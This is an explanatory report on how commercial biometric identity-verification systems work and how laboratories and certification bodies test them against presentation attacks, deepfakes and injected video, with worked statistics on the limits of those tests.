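# Security Auditing of Commercial AI Identity Systems: How It Works and Where It Fails

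## What does an AI identity check do, and where can it be attacked?

An AI identity check is software that uses a face, a fingerprint, a voice or a photographed document to decide whether a person is who they claim to be. Banks, government agencies and websites usually buy these checks from specialist companies and run them when someone opens an account, applies for a benefit or tries to get back into an account after losing a password. A wrong decision can give an impostor an account in someone else's name or deny an honest customer access to an account or benefit.

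Security auditing of these products examines how easily an attacker can get a false identity past them and how well the companies running them protect the data they collect. It includes laboratory tests with photographs and masks, reviews of a company's software and procedures, simulated attacks, and assessments that some laws require.

Suppose Ruth wants to open a bank account from home. The bank's app asks her to photograph her driving licence and take a selfie, often a short video, and a minute later she learns whether she has an account. This process is called identity proofing, and it establishes, usually once at enrolment, that a person is who they claim to be. *Identity Proofing Overview*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into resolution (collecting enough information to single out one real person), validation (confirming that the evidence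 is genuine and accurate) and verification (confirming that the applicant is the evidence's rightful owner). NIST calls the process remote unattended proofing when it runs without staff. Many of the weaknesses in this kind of check arise because the company running it controls neither the room nor the phone.

### Capture and injection

The phone's camera records the licence and Ruth's face, and the app sends the images to a server. An attacker in Ruth's place can choose the lighting, camera and frame rate. According to *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023), a joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, an attacker can use this freedom to hide attacks that better conditions would expose. The agencies therefore want enforced minimum standards for the video, such as a resolution of 720p.

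An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds false images or video into the system digitally. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe every type of remote proofing as vulnerable to this in some way, including video calls with a trained agent. They require providers to look for warning signs such as a virtual camera (software that imitates a camera) or a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions.

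*Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that injection attacks were about five times as common in 2022 as presentation attacks, in which the attacker holds a fake up to the real camera. The figure comes from iProov, which sells protection against both, so the ratio is less reliable than the finding that injection was more common. ENISA's reasons for the growth in injection attacks are easier to accept: attackers can automate them, rent the computing power and buy the skills from other criminals.

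### The document

Next the software examines the licence. It reads the text, looks for signs of tampering and compares any barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed details. The provider also checks Ruth's name and date of birth against outside records, such as those of the licensing authority. The threat here is a forged document, which may be a complete fabrication, a real licence with a new photograph, or a digitally edited image. The outside records help against invented people, but much less when the forger has copied a real person's details and changed only the picture.

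Remote checks are weak at this step because identity documents are designed to be examined by hand. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* (July 2025) notes that a video check cannot properly examine raised surfaces, microprint or ultraviolet features. Both agencies prefer to read the chip that some documents carry, but some countries restrict this by law. Some passports also have chips that protect the data from alteration but don't prove that the passport is present, so an attacker who has recorded the data once can reuse it.

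NIST allows automated document checks to accept up to one in ten forgeries and to refuse up to one in ten genuine documents. For face matching, the limit is one false match in 10,000. The forgery and face-matching limits are not directly comparable, because forgers are trying to get through, while the face-matching limit concerns random strangers. Still, if a document check accepts a tenth of forgeries, the system depends heavily on the checks that follow.

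Testing is also less developed for document checks. In July 2024, Biometric Update's *Testing for biometric identity verification still maturing* reported a talk by Chris Allgrove, a director of the testing laboratory Ingenium, who pointed out that in many places it is illegal to possess the forged documents a laboratory would need. A year later, ANSSI and BSI were still asking for test criteria for document checks similar to those for biometrics.

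### Liveness

The selfie has to come from a living person in front of the phone. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the phone's real camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which companies often call liveness detection, tries to recognise these fakes. It may look passively for the texture of paper or the flatness of a screen, or it may ask Ruth to turn her head at an unpredictable moment, so that an old recording won't match the request.

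Fakes vary enormously in quality. ENISA rates printed photos as relatively unsuccessful and advanced silicone masks as the most successful. NIST requires remote systems to accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentations in testing. Laboratories also report several other error rates, including APCER, the rate at which attacks get through, and BPCER, the rate at which the detector stops genuine people.

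Liveness detection checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, not whose face it is. A thief holding Ruth's licence can pass this check by smiling into the camera without a disguise, so the system relies on the face matcher to detect that he isn't Ruth.

### Matching faces, and the trade-off in the threshold

A face matcher turns the selfie and the licence photo into long lists of numbers, then compares the lists to produce a similarity score. Ruth's selfie will never match her licence photo perfectly, because she has aged and the light is different. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats two photos as showing the same person.

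The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent attempts that the system lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. Here is an invented example, with 10,000 honest applicants, 100 fraudsters and scores from 0 to 100.

| Score needed to pass | Honest applicants refused | Fraudsters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 (1%) | 8 (8%) |
| 70 | 300 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
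| 80 | 900 (9%) | 1 (1%) |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 stops seven more fraudsters but also turns away 800 more honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a fraudulent account costs the bank and how many of the 800 try again.

The matcher alone has two error rates. The false match rate is how often it treats different people as one, and the false non-match rate is how often it treats one person as two. NIST requires a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100, and it also limits how much worse the rates may be for any demographic group. Good products do far better than these limits on good pictures. NIST runs a continuing evaluation of face matchers, and Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by one of the competing vendors, summarises the results as of October 2026. On police mugshots, with the threshold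 set for one false match in 100,000, the best algorithm missed 0.20% of genuine pairs and the median one 0.44%. At the same setting, the best missed 3.34% and the median 13.17% on images from unsupervised kiosks, which are probably closer to a picture taken on Ruth's sofa.

### Why a good matcher accepts a good copy

All these false match rates come from comparing people who are not trying to look alike. The volume on authentication (recognising a returning user) in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) limits the use of biometrics partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

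A look-alike can fool a face matcher without using any technology. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, ran face matchers on photographs of twins. They set the threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex would match. Five of the most accurate algorithms accepted more than 99% of identical-twin pairs and between 78% and 85% of same-sex fraternal pairs. More accurate algorithms were no better at telling twins apart. Raising the threshold was impractical because the matchers would have rejected too many genuine people to be useful. These were prototypes from 2021 and early 2022, and some may have improved since, but the difficulty is inherent in the task because matchers measure resemblance and twins look alike.

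A deepfake, a synthetic image or video of a real person, lets any attacker present a victim's face as their own. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack using a simple model of a bank's remote check. The system accepts an applicant who passes both face verification, which compares the video with the document photo, and liveness detection, which looks at the video alone. The attacker obtains a document with the victim's photo, uses that one photo to generate a moving face in real time, and submits it as the selfie. The fake passes face verification because it shows the same face as the photo, and it passes liveness detection because it can make whatever movements the app requests.

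The document here is genuine, and the fake is made from it. A better matcher would not help and could make things worse, because it recognises the right face more reliably through blur and bad lighting, and the copy has the right face. A higher threshold would not help either, because the copy scores about as well as Ruth does. In this model, the deepfake is assumed to be convincing, and how often real attackers manage that against real products is an empirical question. Protection against a convincing one has to come from detecting the fake or the injection. NIST likewise says that comparing faces does not prevent these attacks, and that liveness detection makes them harder but cannot stop every case.

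The check is also weaker because faces are public, and anyone can photograph Ruth in the street. The NIST volume on authentication states that "biometric characteristics do not constitute secrets."

### Decision and storage

The system now combines the results and passes Ruth, refuses her or sends her case to a human reviewer. It may also use signals unrelated to her face. NIST recommends checks such as whether someone has recently moved the applicant's phone number to another device, and whether one device is making many applications. Some services have staff review every case, while others send only low scores to a person. The second approach is cheaper, but a good fake gets a high score, so no person reviews it.

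The typical threat at this point is a software flaw. If the bank's server accepted a "check passed" message without confirming where it came from, an attacker would not need a mask or deepfake. ANSSI and BSI call the provider's information system, including its web and mobile apps, an important hazard, though their paper is mainly about faces and documents. They also worry that insiders with access to the matching model or its training data might plant a hidden weakness. Because companies keep retraining their models, a finding about one version may not hold for the next; the agencies want auditing and vulnerability testing after every update.

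One kind of fraud gets past every step described so far without forgery or a software flaw. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* describes an attacker who poses as a potential employer and persuades a real person to hand over their identity evidence. In a variant, the victim completes the whole check with their own licence and face, but is deceived about its purpose.

Finally, somebody stores the records, which may include the licence image, the selfie video and the numerical template of Ruth's face, and a thief could steal them. NIST requires encryption of stored personal information and a published retention period for biometric data. Ruth can't change her face the way she could change a stolen password. Methods for making face templates revocable exist, but few products offer them. A thief who takes the whole file also gets a picture of a valid licence and a video of its owner,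 which is most of what an impostor needs to start a new identity check as Ruth.

### Fingerprints, voices and ages

Other checks follow much the same chain with a different sensor. An attacker can present a fingerprint reader with a fake finger made from a print the victim left on a glass, or play a recording or a synthetic voice to a voice system. The NIST volume on authentication bars voice comparison, though NIST's overview of identity proofing still lists voiceprints among the characteristics a system may compare. Age checks either read a birth date from a document or estimate age from a face. An estimate needs no matching step, because the check doesn't have to establish who the visitor is, but a mask or an injected video is still a threat.

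### Who tests, who certifies and who pays

Ruth deals only with the bank, which is called the relying party because it acts on the result of the check. The bank pays a vendor for the product or service, and the vendor may have built its system partly from other companies' components.

A vendor that wants proof of quality goes to a laboratory. Under the *Face Verification Certification Process Overview* from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login and identity products, the vendor chooses a laboratory accredited by the alliance and signs a contract with it for the testing. The vendor must also supply the set-up on which the laboratory runs the tests (FIDO Alliance, 2024) and pay for the certificate. In 2022, certification under the alliance's document-checking programme cost $10,000 for members and $13,000 for everyone else, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO debuts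 document authenticity certification for mobile and remote ID verification*. The bank pays the vendor, which pays the laboratory and the certification body. The bank relies on the result without being the laboratory's client, and Ruth has no contract with any of the testers.

Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware* (2025) describes a laboratory, BixeLab, certifying a vendor, Aware. BixeLab is accredited by the FIDO Alliance and by NVLAP, a US government programme that accredits laboratories. Other certification bodies, such as the Kantara Initiative, assess whole services. Kantara certifies them against NIST's guidelines, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported in July 2026 that Kantara's new criteria followed the latest version. Regulators, who are outside this commercial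 chain, decide whether a bank or agency must obtain any of these assurances and can penalise those that fail to comply.

People use the words test, audit, certification and accreditation loosely, but they mean different things. A test measures something by a specified method. For example, a laboratory shows the product a set of masks and counts how many get through. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), stresses that a test produces information but does not include an attestation, which is a formal statement that the product meets the requirements. An audit compares what an organisation does with what a standard requires, typically through records, interviews and observation. In certification, an independent body decides from test or audit reports whether the product or service meets the standard, and issues the statement. Accreditation applies to the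 assessors. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) *Glossary* defines it as a third party's formal recognition that a body is competent to carry out specific assessment tasks. Accreditation bodies have their own international standard to follow and, ANSI adds, may be reviewed by their peers.

A vendor can therefore truthfully say that an accredited laboratory tested its product even if the product did badly. A pass also depends on who set the pass mark. In the talk that Biometric Update reported, Allgrove said the main international standards for biometric testing are sound guides to how to measure but do not set the score a product should reach.

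The other thing to look for is scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers only the cord is no use for electrical safety because it leaves out the heating element. Ruth's bank might buy a product with a certificate for its liveness detector. That certificate covers only the target of evaluation, which is the exact version and configuration that the laboratory evaluated. Someone else would have to examine the document reader, the server code and the stored selfies.

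## How do laboratories test whether a photo, mask or fake finger gets through?

The app that photographed Ruth contains a liveness detector, and the vendor has probably sent some version of it to a laboratory. In outline, laboratory staff make fakes of volunteers, hold them up to the real camera a few hundred times and count how often the product accepts one.

Laboratories generally follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing PAD. According to ISO (2023), it covers the principles and methods of testing, the reporting of results and a classification of known attacks. Like the other main standards for biometric testing, it sets no pass mark. iBeta, a Colorado laboratory that tests many of the products on the market, gave its own limits in *PAD Testing* (2022), and the FIDO Alliance has chosen quite different ones.

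### Agreeing what to test

The vendor and the laboratory first agree on what will be tested, called the target of evaluation. This may be the liveness detector alone or the whole system, from the camera to the final decision. The vendor then sets the threshold, which cannot change during testing under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook for the alliance's biometric certificates. Otherwise a vendor could make the detector stricter for the fakes and more lenient for the honest volunteers.

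The laboratory also records the software version and the device. iBeta's *Yoti PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers one build of a liveness check from the British company Yoti, running in the Safari browser on an iPhone 16 Pro. The result is weaker evidence of how the check performs on a cheap Android phone with a poor camera, and an attacker can choose which phone to use.

### Choosing and making the fakes

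Laboratories call each kind of fake a species. Fakes of one species share a production method and differ only in the person they copy, so a face printed on one model of printer is one species and a face shown on a tablet is another. iBeta chooses which species to test and does not take requests from clients. The FIDO Alliance requires 14 species, four of which the laboratory must tailor to how the product works. It also requires 15 volunteers, and the laboratory makes one fake of each species for each volunteer, or 210 in all.

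The volunteers cooperate fully, posing for photographs, recording videos and sometimes sitting for a cast of their face. On the web page where it publishes its results, *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, iBeta argues that willing volunteers yield better fakes and so a harder test. That seems right. For fingerprint tests, iBeta may take a mould directly from a volunteer's finger, but the FIDO Alliance excludes such moulds. Its laboratories start from a print left on a surface, a scan or a photograph.

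The laboratory then has to check that the fakes are convincing, because a product might otherwise get a perfect score against masks that don't resemble their targets. One method the FIDO Alliance suggests is to try each fake on another system that has no liveness detector.

The laboratory must send the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the fakes "well in advance of testing", which gives the vendor time to train its detector on the same kinds of fake. A pass is therefore good evidence that the detector catches fakes the vendor knew about, but weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind.

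### Attack levels

Laboratories grade fakes by the time, skill and money an attacker would need. The table lists the levels used for face products by iBeta and by the FIDO Alliance's face verification programme, which certifies products that compare a selfie with a document photo. The examples for iBeta's first two levels come from its 2022 guide.

| Level | Time and skill | Typical fakes | Attacks | Most that may succeed |
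|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta 1 | 8 hours per species, no expertise, materials up to $30 | Photos, paper masks, short videos on a screen | 900 (6 species) | 0% |
| iBeta 2 | 2 to 4 days, some experience, materials up to $300 | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation | 750 (5 species) | 1% |
| iBeta 3 | 7 days, at least 10 earlier PAD tests | Hyper-realistic masks in a tailored setting | 450 (3 species) | 5% |
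| FIDO A | Under a day, layman | Photos on paper or screen, deepfakes made from one photo | 900 (6 species) | 7% per species, 4% across A and B |
| FIDO B | Under a week, proficient | Paper masks, replayed video, deepfakes made from several images | 1,200 (8 species) | 7% per species, 4% across A and B |

iBeta and the FIDO Alliance grade the same fakes differently. iBeta treats a paper mask as a beginner's fake, while the FIDO Alliance puts it in Level B. Silicone masks appear at iBeta's second level, but the FIDO Alliance puts them in Level C, which its certification test does not include. A product can therefore hold a FIDO certificate without being tested against silicone masks, the type of fake that ENISA rated most successful. The FIDO test also leaves out twins and injected video.

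Vendors often write as if the levels came from ISO. iBeta also attributed "two main levels" to the standard in its 2022 guide, but its current page describes the levels as its own. VU Security, a vendor that iBeta has tested, writes on its page *ISO/IEC 30107-3* that the industry's most repeated mistake is believing that the levels come from the standard.

Another laboratory can use the same label for a smaller test. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a Level 3 test in which BixeLab made 100 attacks with four species, compared with iBeta's 450 with three. BixeLab publicly stated that it had tested the product "in compliance with" the standard's specifications for testing and reporting. Read literally, that describes how BixeLab ran the test but not how well the product did.

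### Presenting the fakes and counting

At iBeta, testers present three fakes, then one genuine face, and repeat until they reach 150 attacks and 50 genuine attempts for the species or run out of time. The genuine attempts are there because a detector that refuses everybody would stop every mask. The two basic measures are:

APCER = attacks of one species that the detector classifies as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species

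BPCER = genuine attempts that the detector classifies as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

The laboratory calculates APCER separately for each species, and the highest figure matters most. If five species fail in all 150 attempts each and a sixth succeeds in 15 of its 150, the highest APCER is 10%. Pooling all 900 attempts gives 1.7%, but that figure is of little use to the bank, because an attacker who discovers the sixth species will stop using the other five.

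When a product doesn't react to a fake at all, laboratories report this in a separate non-response rate, not as a success for the attacker. Under the FIDO rules, if a product shows no reaction to a material after the laboratory has tried at least three fakes, the laboratory may skip the rest and record a 0% attack success rate. The report must disclose this, but a reader who sees only the headline rate would not know that the laboratory had skipped tests.

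iBeta now fails products whose BPCER is above 15%, or 10% at Level 3. Originally it had no limit, and it later introduced one of 20%, so some of the oldest results on its page come from tests in which a detector could have turned away any number of honest people. Even 15% is generous. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 honest applicants would wrongly stop 1,500 of them at the first attempt. iBeta's public letters leave out the measured BPCER and refer readers to the unpublished final report, so Ruth's bank can't tell from a letter whether the product troubles one honest customer in a hundred or one in seven.

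If the laboratory tests the whole system, a fake has to pass the liveness detector and also match the victim. The measure is then the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR):

IAPAR = attacks of one species that end in acceptance ÷ all attacks of that species

If 20 of 150 masks pass as live but only five of those also match the volunteer's licence photo, the detector's APCER is 13.3% and the system's IAPAR is 3.3%. IAPAR is closer to what a bank wants to know, because an attacker must both pass as live and match the photo. APCER shows how much the bank relies on the matcher to stop attacks. The matcher offers hardly any protection against a good deepfake built from the victim's own photo, so the two rates will be nearly the same.

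### What zero successes can show

Most published results give an APCER of 0%. In the Yoti test, iBeta made 450 attacks and none succeeded. iBeta's *Identy Fingerprint PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 900 attacks on each of two devices, also without success. A detector with a real weakness can still score 0% in a short test, so the score doesn't prove that fakes don't work.

If a fake succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

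| Attacks, if none succeeds | Where a test of this size occurs | Upper 95% bound | Successes per 10,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | BixeLab's Level 3 test, average per species | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 75 | iBeta partial retest, per species | 3.9% | 390 |
| 150 | iBeta or FIDO, per species | 2.0% | 200 |
| 900 | iBeta Level 1, all species | 0.33% | 33 |
| 2,100 | FIDO, all species | 0.14% | 14 |

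So a system that accepts none of 150 latex masks could still have a true attack success rate near 2%, or about 200 accepted masks in 10,000 attempts. The tighter limits in the last two rows apply only to the average over the laboratory's mix of fakes, so they can't rule out a 2% rate for the species an attacker would choose.

### Why using the same mask again adds less

The calculation assumed that attempts are independent, but laboratory attempts aren't. The FIDO Alliance's 150 attacks per species come from 15 fakes used ten times each. If one mask has badly made eyes, the detector will probably reject it all ten times for the same reason, and the tester will learn roughly as much from the ten attempts as from one.

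A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of times the tester uses each fake and r is the correlation between repeated attempts with the same fake. With m = 10 and a mild correlation of 0.1, 150 attempts are equivalent to about 79 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 2% to about 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 27, and the bound is about 10%. In the extreme case, where each mask either always works or never does, the test provides 15 independent observations and the bound is 18%.

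Nobody outside the laboratory can tell which of these applies, because iBeta's letters give the number of attacks but not the number of separate masks. Even with that number, the correlation would be hard to measure when every attempt fails. Varying the light, angle and distance between attempts helps, and the FIDO Alliance encourages testers to allow some natural variation. Making more masks would help more, but hyper-realistic masks are expensive.

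### How strict are the pass marks?

At iBeta's first level, a product fails if even one of 900 attacks succeeds. The limits are looser at higher levels because the fakes are better. Applied to the whole test, they would allow seven successes in 750 attacks at Level 2 and 22 in 450 at Level 3.

The zero limit can fail a very good detector and pass a flawed one. A detector that lets through one fake in a thousand, whatever the species, has only a 41% chance of passing a test of 900 attacks. One that stops five species completely but lets through 1% of the sixth has a 22% chance. Because chance plays a large part in tests of this size, it is reasonable to allow retries, and iBeta does. *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update, says that a company may retry twice after failing the preliminary review and once after failing the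 test itself. With one retry and no changes, the second detector's chance of passing would rise to 39%. A sensible vendor would fix the fault before retrying, but the public can't check whether it did, because iBeta posts letters only for passes, and only if the vendor agrees.

The FIDO Alliance allows up to 10 successes in 150 attacks for each species. For face verification, it also limits successes to 4% of all 2,100 attacks, which is 84. A separate programme for biometric components, such as the fingerprint reader in a login device, has a lower tier that allows 22 successes in 150 attacks.

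The alliance applies a stricter test to false acceptances of ordinary strangers and false rejections of genuine users than to fakes. For those two errors, the upper end of an 80% confidence bound must fall below the limit, so a smaller test needs a lower observed error rate to pass. For fakes, the alliance compares only the observed rate with the limit, which is 7%. Ten successful fakes in 150 attempts is a rate of 6.7%, which passes, but the 80% upper bound is about 9%, even if the attempts were independent. Under the rule for strangers, the same limit would allow only seven successes.

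The FIDO Alliance says vendors build products to beat the limit comfortably, because a product that only just met it could fail by bad luck. The published results support this. On the alliance's public list of certified products, the overall IAPAR for face verification ranged from 0.00% to 1.76% in September 2026. The highest rate, for the Finnish company Candour, works out to 37 accepted fakes in a full test of 2,100.

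A success rate per try also understates a persistent attacker's chance of getting in. The FIDO rules let a face verification service give each user up to five tries. If the tries are independent, someone whose fake works 7% of the time has a 30% chance of getting in at least once within five tries.

These limits are policy choices, and the alliance has changed its own several times. A 2018 draft would have accepted attack success rates of up to 20% for most species and 50% for the others. The alliance set the limit at 7% in 2020 and added the 15% tier a year later. One of the current editors of the rules works for iProov, which holds a certificate under them. This is normal in industry standards, since most people who understand the tests work for the companies that take them, but it is a reason not to treat 7% as a neutral scientific finding.

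### Who checks the laboratory?

iBeta's accreditation, like BixeLab's, comes from NVLAP. NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2021) lists ISO/IEC 30107-3 among the standards to which iBeta could test and ran for one year. ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories. NVLAP audits iBeta's procedures and report templates, and it has also policed the laboratory's language. iBeta used to call its results certifications and stopped after an NVLAP audit in March 2019.

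The FIDO Alliance runs its own accreditation program for laboratories. According to *FIDO Accredited Biometric Laboratories*, the program builds on ISO/IEC 17025, adds requirements for technical competence and makes every biometric tester attend training and pass an exam. The Alliance also asks its staff to check that laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes. iBeta's test procedures don't follow a comparable set of common rules, so a buyer comparing letters from two laboratories needs to look at the number of attacks and the species of fake used.

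### What can a vendor show to a buyer?

A vendor might offer Ruth's bank a laboratory's letter, a FIDO certificate or an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international framework for assessing the security of IT products.

| | Laboratory letter (iBeta) | FIDO face verification certificate | Common Criteria evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark | The laboratory | The FIDO Alliance | The evaluation rules, through the strength of attacker the product must resist |
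| What the public can see | Attack count and APCER, if the vendor agrees | False acceptance, false rejection and IAPAR | Usually a certificate, a summary report and the vendor's security claims |
| Version covered | The version tested | The listed version, plus updates the alliance accepts | The version evaluated |
| Expiry | None | Three years, plus six months' grace | Usually five years |
| What leads to a retest | The vendor's request | Expiry, or certain changes and vulnerabilities | Expiry or a major change |

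iBeta warns in an announcement about its results page that a result is valid only for the version tested. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) covers version 2.4.2 of the liveness software in a device made by Iris ID. Five months later, iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025) covered version 2.5.3. Iris ID can truthfully advertise both levels, although neither letter shows that a single version passed both. Shufti Pro, another vendor on iBeta's list, passed the three levels with three different versions between October 2024 and April 2026.

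A vendor can ask for a partial retest to keep its letter current. Biometric Update's *Yoti confirms compliance for MyFace liveness tool with iBeta PAD retests* reported that Yoti, which had passed Level 2 in February 2023, requested one in 2025. iBeta's *Yoti Levels 1 and 2 Partial Test Confirmation Letter* (2025) records 75 attacks for each of 11 species on the new version, none of them successful. Yoti did more than iBeta required, since a vendor that never asks for a retest still keeps its letter on iBeta's site, where the oldest dates from August 2018.

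FIDO certificates expire. FIDO Alliance's *IDV Face Verification L1R1 Certificate* (2024), issued to iProov in July 2024, runs until January 2028, including the six-month grace period. If a vendor changes the hardware, significantly updates the software or learns of a vulnerability, the FIDO Alliance requires it to write an impact analysis. The alliance's staff then decide whether the change is harmless, needs a limited re-examination or requires a new certificate. This helps considerably, but it relies on the vendor to recognise an update as significant and report it. If the alliance suspends a certificate, it removes the product from the public list without announcing why.

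The published IAPAR is also an average across species. Figures such as 1.05% and 1.76% can't come from a single species with 150 attempts, because each success would add two-thirds of a percentage point. If a product scored 1.05%, its 22 failures may have been spread evenly across species, or ten of them may have come from one. The evidence on face matching at Level 1 is also limited. The laboratory needs only 25 volunteers and has to show that fewer than 1 in 100 strangers would get through. The claim of 1 in 10,000, the level NIST requires, relies on the vendor's own test data, which the laboratory checks for consistency with its own results.

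In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor sets out what the product should resist, and evaluators search for attacks that defeat it. They rate each attack by factors such as time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to the victim's face or fingerprint. The FIDO Alliance based its levels on a simplified version of these factors. A reliable attack within the agreed strength can make the product fail, no matter how many other fakes it stopped, so evaluators have a reason to keep working on a promising mask instead of moving on after 150 tries. ISO/IEC 19989 adapts the framework to biometrics. Its third part covers PAD, but only for products that use one type of biometric characteristic, such as a face (ISO, 2020).

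Some vendors are now certified against several standards. *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* (Liang, 2026) reports that ShareID's certification covers ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO/IEC 19989-3 and CEN/TS 18099, a specification for detecting injection attacks.

The most useful document is usually the laboratory's full report. Under the FIDO rules, the laboratory must give it to the vendor and the alliance, and only the vendor may pass it to anyone else. FaceTec has published one, BixeLab's report on a 2023 test of a product that used FaceTec's software. For each species, it lists the number of attacks, how many succeeded, the APCER and the non-response rate. Ruth's bank could require a report like that before buying.

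## How are attacks with injected video tested?

Ruth's bank would learn nothing about injection from even the most complete laboratory report on liveness detection, because the testers held every fake up to a real camera. The tests follow the ISO/IEC 30107 standards, which describe nine points where a biometric system can be attacked but cover testing only at the sensor. Injection happens one step later, between the sensor and the software that analyses the picture, so a product can pass every level of PAD testing without being tested against injected video.

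For years vendors had no agreed way to show that they could stop injection attacks. Germany's BSI and the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) were already examining these attacks in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published the first standard for testing injection attack detection (IAD), a technical specification called CEN/TS 18099. Its introduction, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, states that no national or international standard for such attacks existed.

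### Where false data can enter

Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reported a talk in which Ingenium's Chris Allgrove said the section exposed to injection attacks lies between the camera and the software that compares the faces or coordinates the check. This section has three parts.

| Where | What the attacker does | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the app | Imitates a camera, or simulates a whole phone on a computer | Looking for virtual cameras, simulators and altered phones |
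| Inside the app | Changes what the app receives when it asks for a picture | Making the app harder to analyse and alter |
| After the app | Replaces the data on the way to the server | Encrypting and signing the data |

The attacker can inject the photograph of the licence as well as the selfie. Computers are easier to exploit than phones because many ordinary programs can imitate a webcam. Allgrove said most attacks on phones target Android devices.

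No app can verify with certainty that its pictures come from the real camera. A camera that signed its images would help a lot, but Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that experts thought such hardware was unlikely to become mandatory soon.

### What CEN/TS 18099 requires

A public draft from July 2024 describes how the test works. France's standards body, AFNOR, submitted the draft to ISO as the basis for an international standard, and ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) contains it in full. The published European version has almost the same chapter headings.

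The evaluator varies the injection method, which is the route by which false data replace the camera's picture, and the false content, which might be a recording of the victim, a deepfake or an entirely synthetic face. Vendors can block a method by detecting a virtual camera, and they may expose the content by looking for blur around the mouth or asking for an unpredictable movement. The draft recommends doing both, so that an attacker has to get past both defences.

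The evaluation doesn't cover masks and photographs shown to the camera, attacks on other parts of the system, or injected fakes that the product rejects for poor quality. It also doesn't cover how well the vendor has implemented its cryptography, which is strange because the draft requires vendors to protect the channel from camera to server cryptographically. Someone else has to check that they did it properly.

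There are three levels.

| Level | Kinds of false content | Methods of injection | Effort | Attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Vendor's own declaration, or 2 to 3 person-days at an evaluation centre | Under 20 points |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Under 40 points |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | Any score, unless the attack is impractical |

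A vendor can therefore claim the Basic level without anyone having attacked its product.

The points measure how difficult an attack is. The evaluator scores each attack on seven factors, once for creating it and once for repeating it. Here is an invented attack, scored first when an expert develops it and again after someone starts selling a ready-made tool. Each pair of numbers gives the score for creating the attack, then the score for repeating it.

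| Factor | Expert develops the attack | Ready-made tool on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 + 3 | 1 + 0 |
| Expertise | 5 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 2 + 2 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 4 + 6 | 2 + 4 |
| Access to the product | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Supervision during the check | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | 40 (High) | 11 (Basic) |

Access to the victim's face scores nothing because anyone can find a picture online.

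A successful attack counts if the evaluator can repeat it at least once. As in a Common Criteria evaluation, one such attack within the level's range of points is enough to fail the product. An attack that scores above the range is reported as a residual risk and doesn't affect the result. A product could therefore pass at the Substantial level even if the expert's 40-point attack defeats it.

The laboratory also tests how often the product wrongly refuses honest people. It runs at least 300 genuine transactions, and the share refused must match the vendor's declared rate. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%, or 45 refusals in 300. iBeta uses the same limit in most of its PAD tests.

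### What share succeeds, or can anyone get in?

Biometric testers and information security testers both deal with injection attacks, but they test differently. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Andrew Hughes, a FaceTec executive who sits on the ISO committee, explained that biometric testers run large trials and calculate how likely an attack is to succeed, while information security testers ask "did I get in or not?" CEN/TS 18099 uses the biometric approach for honest users and the security approach for attackers.

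A success rate can be misleading for injection because an attacker who finds one method that works can automate it. Even if a product stopped 99% of a laboratory's injected videos, criminals might repeatedly use the methods that worked in the other 1%.

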